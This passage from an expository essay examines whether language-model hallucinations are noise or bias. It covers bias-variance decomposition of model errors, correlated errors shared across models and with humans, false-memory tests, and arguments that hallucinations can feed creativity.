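Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for false answers that persist whatever the wording or decoding setting, including these consistent errors. They argue that this is closer to the clinical meaning, because the necessary memory is missing or inaccessible. They use *semantic illusion* for an error that some rewording or setting can correct. The term comes from the finding that people who know the story of Noah will still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, co-wrote both papers.

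| What happens when researchers ask again | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A different false answer each time, with no doubt expressed | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The right answer on some attempts and a false one on others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same false answer every time, with no doubt expressed | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

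The three birthdays DeepSeek gave belong in the first row if no rewording of the question would have produced the right date or an admission of doubt. Clinical usage doesn't settle which definition is better, because patients who confabulate may repeat the same false story for weeks or tell a new one each time someone asks.

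## Whether model errors are random or patterned

If hallucinations were noise, a model's answers would scatter around the right one, and averaging enough of them would remove the error. The more of the error that changes from run to run, the more averaging can remove.

Suppose two invented models each answer the same question ten times: in what year did a certain bridge open? The right answer is 1930.

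| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 | 1934 |
| Model B | 1933 | 1925 | 1936 | 1929 | 1925 | 1931 | 1935 | 1928 | 1925 | 1933 | 1930 |

Neither model is ever right, and the average squared distance from 1930 is 16 for both. But averaging Model A's answers gives 1934, while averaging Model B's gives exactly 1930. The error splits into bias and noise in the same way as it did for the judges' sentences:

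$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

Here $t$ is the right answer, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the model's answers and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The first term on the right-hand side is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which measures noise. Model A's error is all bias (4² = 16) and Model B's is all variance. If each of Model B's answers were four years later, its error would be 32, half from bias and half from variance. Averaging $k$ independent answers divides the variance by $k$ but doesn't change the bias.

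### How much of the error varies

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this decomposition to study whether highly capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$$

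The sums run over all the questions in a test. Model A would score 0 and Model B would score 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Options such as B and D can't be averaged, so for multiple-choice questions the researchers treated each answer as a list of probabilities, one per option, and measured its distance from a list that gives the right option 1 and the others 0.

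Each question received at least 30 answers. For GPQA and MMLU, the model answered each question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before it. Part of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt and isn't noise in the strict sense.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this, and the researchers therefore also split the answers to each question at the median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half was still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model less consistent, because some wrong answers may be plausible only at the end of a long argument, and switching between options may itself make a model write more. Giving the models larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced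 error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones the share of error from variance stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. This share, called error-incoherence, can rise even while variance falls. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 0.8 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3, its total error drops from 1.2 to 0.5, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.6. Similarly, when the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance.

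To test averaging, researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. For a model whose error is half variance, averaging 32 answers would remove about 48 percent of the error, and averaging more could never remove over 50 percent. Actions are also hard to average, since an agent that has deleted a file usually can't go back and try again.

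*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post, objects that the ratio doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with tiny errors could score close to 1, and a broken one that always gives the same answer would score 0. The post also disputes the emphasis on size, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Google's larger Gemma 3 models, for example, were more consistent than the smaller ones on four of five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that some of these points were right, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

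Measuring bias also requires a right answer to compare against. Hägele and colleagues had none when they removed the answer options from the safety questions and let the models write freely, so they could measure only how widely the answers varied. If an answer key were wrong, a model that consistently gave the true answer would appear biased.

### Errors that survive repetition

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call an error *transient* if the model gives different answers when asked again, and *stubborn* if it keeps giving the same wrong one. Semantic entropy can detect only transient errors.

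As models get larger, errors that they repeat across samples make up a growing share of their mistakes on short factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions.

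The mix of random and patterned errors also depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open models the same multiple-choice questions in several versions, for example with the options reordered. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, most errors stayed the same across versions. On Med-HALT, a medical test with broadly similar accuracy, far more answers changed. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35 percent of the Med-HALT questions right in every version, give or take a quarter of a percentage point, yet it changed its answer on about 60 percent of them. Reordering the options doesn't change the information, so this variation is close to noise, and a steady overall score can hide a lot of it.

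More randomness doesn't necessarily mean more errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes tests of a model trained to predict news events. Raising the temperature to about 1.6 left its accuracy near 37 percent, while agreement among its repeated answers fell steadily from 66 percent towards 30. The extra randomness seems to have mostly replaced wrong answers with other wrong answers. The researchers also made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning first. When its answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates, so sampling again would rarely have found it.

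Engineers often treat agreement among repeated answers as a sign that the answer is right. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Participants in a computer science course, 53 in all, had collected the answers by asking questions from GPQA and a mathematics competition 50 times each. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, the largest model had the highest agreement and the lowest correlation. At least 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases.

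Some of this agreement came from the position of an option rather than from a mistaken idea about science. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same answer in every order for only 56 percent of them, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini for 35 percent. Both models were biased against option D, choosing it about 15 percent of the time, whatever it contained, although it should have been right a quarter of the time.

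### Errors that different models share

A persistent error may still be peculiar to one model, and asking several models would then expose it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In the collection with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In the other, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

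Some of the pairs of models were closely related, such as two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. But more accurate models shared more errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a stronger pattern among 15 models that answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, whereas two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The models' average score was about 75 percent. If 15 models with that average made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The actual majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single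 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

Flaws in the test account for some of the shared failures. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models didn't have or a ruling issued after their training, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". But only 27 questions were answered correctly by three or fewer models, so flawed questions probably explain a small part of the pattern.

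Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

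The panel scored 72.0 percent, barely more than its best member's 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94 percent. Some sentences are hard for every model, which can make models fail together, but this shared difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

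$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates on false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose both models accept 20 percent of false claims and $\rho$ is 0.36. They will then both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, whereas halving both error rates reduces it to 4.2 percent.

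Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, the rate of shared acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Open questions may leave more room for individual errors than multiple-choice ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors. This figure isn't comparable with the 60 or 87 percent above, because it is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. But it means that a second model can expose many of the first model's self-consistent errors.

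### How answers can vary and still err together

Manrique and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0, so their result is about each model's leading answer. Hägele and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary between runs. A model can give other answers quite often and still have the same leading answer as other models.

Suppose a question has three options, A is correct, and three hypothetical models choose among them with the probabilities below. The error is the squared distance between lists of probabilities.

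| Model | A (right) | B | C | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Winner of a vote over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Leans to B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.39 | B |
| Leans to A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | A |

The model that leans to B looks noisy, since two of its runs will disagree 54 percent of the time. But voting makes it less accurate. A single run gives the correct answer, A, 30 percent of the time, while a vote over a hundred runs would almost never give A.

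If another company's model has the same probabilities, the two models will choose the same wrong option in 76 percent of the cases where both are wrong, even though each draws its answers randomly and independently of the other. Overlapping training text is a likely reason for models to have similar probabilities. Ding also suggests shared misconceptions and flawed questions, but none of these experiments isolates the cause.

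Of the three models, the one that leans to A has the highest error-incoherence and is the only one that voting would correct. Variance alone doesn't determine whether voting helps, because the right answer also has to be the most probable one.

### Which errors count as noise

A model's error is noise to the extent that it varies between runs on the same text and would average out over many runs. When the model that usually answers A answers B instead, the mistake is noise. Model A's repeated answer of 1934 is not noise, and neither is several models' shared preference for the same wrong option.

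The three birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3 are a mixed case. Noise explains which false date appeared on a given run. But if the model had no information favouring the true date, voting over its answers or averaging them would reveal it only by luck.

Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on whether one is looking at a single model or a panel. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count stable differences between judges as noise in the court, and one could treat a panel of models the same way. A consistent error that only one model makes is then a bias in that model but noise in the panel, and a majority vote can remove it. A consistent error that most of the models share is a bias in the panel as well.

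## Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Different models often give the same wrong answers. The argument's third premise holds only if models and people also give the same wrong answers, and equal scores are no evidence that they do. A person and a model that each get 70 out of 100 questions right might miss the same 30 questions, or might have no missed questions in common.

### Agreement beyond chance

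Two respondents will agree on many questions by luck. If each is right 70 percent of the time and their errors fall independently, both will be right on about 49 questions in 100 (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they will agree on 58. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of people with image-recognition networks, corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

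Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance. For two respondents who each score 70 out of 100:

| Both wrong | Both right | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% | −0.43 |
| 9 | 49 | 58% | 0 |
| 18 | 58 | 76% | 0.43 |
| 30 | 70 | 100% | 1 |

People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so it would be unfair to expect a kappa of 1 from a model. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and vision models group shapes. The average kappa between two people was 0.49, and individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. But disagreement among people doesn't always explain why models match them poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared 20 models with people on questions about images. When people could take their time, the models' agreement with them was only modest, and the people differed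 too little from one another to explain this.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a bridge opened in 1930, a person who says 1925 and a model that says 1934 count as agreeing. So a study's result can depend on whether it compares kinds of question, single questions or particular wrong answers.

### Everyday cause and effect

The closest match so far comes from everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with a missing word and two options for it. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on a table, so turning on the stove shouldn't warm it. The 433 questions were of 11 kinds, and each kind came in two forms, one about the outcome and the other about the cause.

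People got 71 percent right, where guessing would give 50. They scored 92 percent when an action actually changed an object's state, but only 58 percent on compass directions involving nearby objects. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali, but many people chose south. They did somewhat better when the object was a distant city.

Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, fitted the human data best. Across the 22 combinations of kind and form, its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, though its own accuracy was only 61 percent. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 percent and matched people less well, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people found harder, so the same questions can be harder for a model even when it gets them right.

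A correlation between averages doesn't show what happens inside each group. Within single kinds of question, the match was moderate, partly because only about 18 people answered each question. With so few people, luck could easily move a question's human score by 10 percentage points. Given this noise, Gemma did well. In 15 of the 22 combinations, its results correlated with individual participants' answers about as well as the participants' average did.

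Studdiford and Lupyan then wrote scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 percent of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When stew was on the table instead, less than 1 percent correctly said that it would get colder. Gemma's answers depended on the object even more than people's did, but not always in the same way. The correlation between Gemma's accuracy and people's across these questions was 0.40, which accounts for 16 percent of the variation in human accuracy, compared with 79 percent for the category averages.

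Some of these human "errors" may be sensible readings of an odd text. Someone who reads that there is stew and that Ali turns on the stove might reasonably assume that Ali is heating the stew. A model trained on human writing could pick up the same assumption. The similarity would still be real, but it would be in how people and models interpret stories, and only indirectly in how they reason about heat.

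### Asking people again

If people's wrong answers were noise from lapses of attention, asking again would often correct them. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and, later in the session, repeated questions that the participants had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60.

That figure shows only that people who did well the first time tended to do well again. Another analysis shows that participants also repeated particular mistakes. The odds of a wrong answer were 3.84 times as high when the participant had got the same question wrong before, after allowing for differences between people and between questions. At that ratio, someone who missed 25 percent of the questions they had earlier got right would miss about 56 percent of the ones they had earlier got wrong.

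Some people may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. The procedure is also a little unclear. The paper describes repeating only the questions that participants got wrong, but the odds ratio also requires some that they got right. However, participants also defended their wrong answers when asked to explain them, which would be strange if they had chosen them by accident. It seems safe to conclude that much of the human error on these questions was stable, with some noise as well.

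The comparison with Gemma leaves out noise on the model's side. For open models, Studdiford and Lupyan measured the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, before any answer was drawn at random. The 0.89 therefore describes how well a model's fixed preferences match the average answers of a group of people.

### Switching off parts of a model

To find out why Gemma resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan examined its *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They made two altered versions of each question. One replaced the painting with a mountain, which changes the content but not the right answer, and the other replaced "north" with "south", which changes the right answer as well. They then copied a head's activity from an altered question into the original and measured how far the model's preference moved. They classed a head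 as content-sensitive if it mattered more for the swap from painting to mountain, and as abstraction-sensitive if it mattered more for the swap from north to south.

Next they set the output of some heads to zero. Removing a few content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the correlation with human accuracy. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing heads at random did. Across the 15 models they analysed this way, removing content-sensitive heads also had a larger effect than removing either of the other two groups.

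This is fairly good evidence that these models resemble people because they respond to incidental content. It isn't conclusive, because removing content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, and a damaged model may stop resembling people for reasons unrelated to content. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything the model computes later.

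The experiment provides much weaker evidence about people, since nobody can switch off the corresponding part of a person, if there is one. It shows that responding to content is enough to produce a human-like pattern of errors in a language model. The direct evidence about people is their behaviour, above all the gap between coffee and stew, which would be hard to explain if they applied an abstract rule about stoves. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern-matching in everyday reasoning. They don't conclude that people lack abstract models of the world, and they point out that a person who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake.

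### Wrong rules for coloured grids

A question with two options has only one wrong answer, but a puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) has a huge number. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

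LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer as a short computer program. They gave a language model the wrong answer and a program that solves the puzzle correctly, and the model proposed changes to a few lines that might produce the wrong answer. They ran the altered program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids. They made 15 attempts for each distinct wrong answer.

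This worked for 49.1 percent of 7,402 wrong human answers. For two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, it worked for 51.5 to 62.8 percent, depending on the model and how much reasoning the researchers allowed it. These shares exclude answers that were only a cell or two away from correct, which LeGris and colleagues removed first as likely misclicks, one kind of noise.

Both people and models tended to oversimplify. On puzzles with a solution written by a person, the programs behind human errors were on average 19.1 percent shorter than the correct program. Some of that difference comes from the method, which can shorten a program but never lengthen it. When LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, the programs were 5.2 percent shorter, so about 14 percentage points are due to the errors themselves. On a smaller set of puzzles, the models' error programs were between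 12 and 29 percent shorter than their controls. GPT-OSS-120B simplified most, and solved the fewest puzzles, when it was allowed the least reasoning.

People and models also used rules that fitted only some of the examples. These partial fits made up about 21 percent of the reconstructed human errors. For the models, the share ranged from 20 percent for GPT-OSS-120B with little reasoning to 40 percent for Qwen. Another 1.7 percent of the human errors came from rules that fitted every example but still gave the wrong answer. The most common type of error for both people and models was using the wrong feature of the puzzle, such as "rightmost" instead of "odd one out".

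However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, human and model success rates had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. The second range somewhat overstates the similarity between different models, because three of the four were GPT-OSS-120B with different amounts of reasoning. But even the lowest correlation between models was well above the highest correlation between people and models.

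LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by counting the operations in the reconstructed programs. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers would pick out the human error 65 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models more often added arithmetic that the puzzle didn't need, while people more often skipped a single step of colouring or drawing. The classifiers did worse, and not reliably better than chance, for the models that solved more puzzles than people did.

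The errors may differ more than that modest result suggests. The classifiers used only crude counts, and only for the roughly half of errors that the method could reconstruct. Language models from a single family proposed all the programs and sorted the errors into types, which could make human and machine errors look more alike than they are. Usually a couple of different programs reproduced the same wrong answer, so nobody can be sure that a given person followed either of them.

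### The same wrong option

School tests allow a more direct comparison of particular wrong answers, because they record which wrong option students prefer. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 questions in subjects from physics to reading comprehension, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. They tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option between 49 and 59 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

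When more accurate models made mistakes, they were no less likely to make the same ones as students. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and chose the students' most common wrong answer in 52 percent of them. The largest got 435 wrong and did so in 59 percent.

This result and Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that more accurate models matched people less well seem to conflict because the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong. Over the whole test, the small model gave the students' most common wrong answer to about 29 percent of the questions, and the large model did so for about 8 percent. A better model therefore makes far fewer human-like mistakes, even if the mistakes it still makes are as human-like as a weaker model's.

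The match was weaker in a second format, where the model scored each option's text separately without seeing the alternatives. Its wrong answers then matched the students' most common wrong answer only 39 to 44 percent of the time. The probabilities that models gave to the wrong options also correlated only weakly or moderately with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37 in the better format. Test writers also design wrong options to be tempting, so a respondent who half knows the subject may choose the same one as the students without sharing their misconception.

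Models sometimes exaggerate a human mistake. In earlier research, people judged that the surgeon in a story was more likely to be the man, and then condemned someone else for making the same judgement. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this too, and to a greater extent than people.

### Opposite weak spots

Most of the models above are no longer among the strongest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4, on tasks that most people can do in a minute or two. People were weakest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76 percent right) and on reasoning and language (77 percent), and strongest on questions about images (84 percent). The models' scores ran in the opposite order, from 98 percent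 on mathematical tasks down to 83 percent on images.

The reversal also appeared across 19 finer categories, where human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

The human scores, however, cover 315 candidate questions, while the model scores cover only the 136 left after Kelly and colleagues dropped flawed questions and those that fewer than three of four people could solve. So only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages.

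The way the researchers chose the questions may have affected even the order. Each candidate question had to be one that at least one model got wrong at least once. A mathematical question that a strong model gets wrong may be unusually fiddly, in which case people would do badly on it too. But the five models used to select the questions showed the same order across all 315, so the later filtering can't have produced the reversal by itself.

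Some individual mistakes by models and people still look alike. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty. This is very close to what people call hallucination in a chatbot. The models sometimes gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed a key detail. These errors and answers that accepted a false premise together made up about 8 percent of the models' wrong answers, while errors in perceiving images made up 73 percent.

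### Remembering words that were not there

Psychologists can produce false memories quite reliably. They show people a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" and later ask whether it included "sleep". Many people say yes. The review *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* notes that people sometimes accept such a *lure* as often as the words they really saw, and often with confidence. People typically accept lures between 55 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the experiment.

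In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave this test to GPT-4.1. It recognised every studied word and accepted 11.4 percent of the lures, compared with 5.3 percent of other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues consider this a human-like effect. It is in the same direction as the effect in people but about a fifth of the size, and small Llama 3 and Mistral models rejected every lure.

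*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results for six open models. The three largest rejected at least 98.9 percent of the lures. A small Gemma model accepted about 20 percent of the lures and no unrelated words, which looks like a weak version of the human effect. A small Qwen model accepted about a third of both the lures and the unrelated words, so it was just bad at the task.

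The comparison is uneven because the model can look back at the list in its input, while a person has to rely on memory. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes a way around this. The models it tested retain earlier text through ordinary attention, which gives access to each earlier token, and through a running summary that they update as they read. With only attention available, the models correctly answered that "sleep" was not on the list. With only the summary, they often answered that it was, but they rarely accepted unrelated words, because the summary had kept the list's topic but not its exact words.

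An even simpler system makes the same mistake. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) used a program that turns words into lists of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Their system "recognised" any word whose list was close enough to that of a studied word, and they set the threshold so that it accepted no unrelated words. It accepted 58.3 percent of the lures, compared with about 55 percent for people.

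The near-identical percentages are probably a coincidence. In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), a similar system that represents words differently accepted only 20.8 percent. But systems that store meanings instead of exact words do seem to reliably confuse words with related meanings.

Language models do produce another sort of false memory when the items in their input overlap heavily. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 long lists that paired invented objects with invented places. The model wrongly accepted 17 percent of new combinations when each object and place appeared in one pair, and 53 percent when each appeared in 20. It still recognised nearly all the real pairs. People's memory for such pairs also gets worse as each item appears in more of them.

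Even when a model remembers about as much as a person, it may forget differently. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes methods that bring the number of digits a model can repeat closer to the number a person can repeat. With one method, 87 percent of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's. The models mostly got digits wrong, while people much more often left some out or added some.

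### How far the match goes

The evidence for shared errors is strongest for questions in words where something familiar suggests the wrong answer, such as stew near a stove or a tempting option in a school test. People and moderately capable models find similar kinds of these questions hard and often choose the same wrong answer. Their difficulties match less closely on individual questions. On the ARC puzzles, people and models share habits such as oversimplifying, but mostly apply them to different puzzles. When tasks include images, people and models may even have opposite weaknesses. The overlap also shrinks as models improve, simply because they make fewer mistakes.

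The errors that match best between models and people are biases. Gemma resembles people in its scores before any random draw, and people tended to repeat the mistakes it shared with them. Liu and colleagues likewise compared the option a model rated most probable with the one that most often misled students. These findings give the third premise some support, but they concern stable errors rather than noise.

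Very little of this evidence concerns invented facts either. Apart from the treaty, nearly all the tests are about reasoning, perception or memory for a list. A natural test would be to ask people and models the same obscure factual questions, forbid them to say "I don't know", and compare what they make up. For birthdays, at least, the comparison would probably show little, because two respondents who know nothing about a date have no reason to be wrong in the same way.

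## Error and randomness as a source of new ideas

Even if a model's false statements look nothing like human mistakes, they might still give people ideas that nobody would otherwise have had, as noise is supposed to do in human thinking. The argument's fourth premise is that such error feeds creativity.

In January 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen defended hallucinations in Marginal Revolution's *What is an optimum degree of LLM hallucination?*. He wrote that users would ideally have a dial, set to zero for fact-checking and higher for poetry or life advice. Until then, he did not want a model that hallucinated less, because many of the false answers contained interesting alternative pictures of the world. He called them "a form of creativity". The journalist Steven Levy made a similar case in Wired. According to *In Defense of AI Hallucinations* (2024), Georgia Tech's notice of the column,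 Levy values hallucinations as prompts for human creativity and as a barrier to machines taking over.

O'Reilly's *AI Hallucinations* describes a case where someone asked ChatGPT to explain a piece of software. The explanation was excellent, except that it mentioned a feature the programming language did not have. The feature made sense, though, and someone could have built it.

Another version of the argument borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances when people make bold conjectures and then try to refute them. Most bold conjectures are false, so perhaps a model that states falsehoods is just carrying out the first step, making conjectures.

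### New and valuable

Researchers usually call something creative if it is both new and valuable, as Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* Hallucinations are often new. In *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Bown describes asking GPT-4 to complete a title beginning "Development and the", from a 2004 paper by Keith L. Downing. GPT-4 added the subtitle "Evolution by Any Other Name?", which belongs to a different paper on a related subject, so the combination was new but wrong. An entirely invented citation would be worse, since it would lead the reader to nothing.

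Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, adds surprise as a third condition and puts the three into a formula:

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

$c$ is how creative an idea is for the person who has it, $p$ is the probability that they think of it straight away, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how well they knew its usefulness beforehand. All four range from 0 to 1. The first row of the table is Simonton's own example, and the other values are invented.

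| Idea | $p$ | $u$ | $v$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An original idea that works well | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| A familiar answer, known to be right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An invented title, used as a citation | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same title, used as an idea for a new paper | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, no amount of novelty can make up for zero usefulness. The last two rows describe the same words used for different purposes. ChatGPT's imaginary language feature was likewise useless for understanding the software but might have been a decent proposal to the language's maintainers. A hallucination becomes valuable when someone finds a use for it other than its original one.

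### Blind does not mean random

Simonton's formula belongs to a theory that the psychologist Donald Campbell published in 1960. Campbell held that people reach new ideas by *blind variation and selective retention*, which means producing many candidates without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do. Thomas Edison searched for a light-bulb filament in roughly this way. A filament had to meet several requirements, and most of the filaments he tried failed at least one, often by burning out too soon.

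Simonton measures how far a person can see in advance that an idea will work by its *sightedness*, $s = puv$, and its blindness is what remains, $1-s$. The original idea in the table has a sightedness of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045, so it is almost entirely blind. This is no accident of the numbers. Creativity and sightedness together can never exceed the idea's usefulness:

$$c + s = u\,[(1-p)(1-v) + pv] \le u$$

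An idea therefore can't be very creative unless it is mostly blind. But the invented citation is completely blind too, and it is worthless.

A "blind" search need not be random, though the word is easily misread that way. Bown compares it to a radar, which sweeps the sky in a fixed circle regardless of where the aircraft are. In Turing's puzzle about a number between 50 and 200, trying 50, 51, 52 and so on would also be a blind search with no randomness. Simonton admits to having equated the two in earlier work, and says that Campbell never required variations to be random. The distinction matters for language models because temperature adds randomness, which a blind search does not need.

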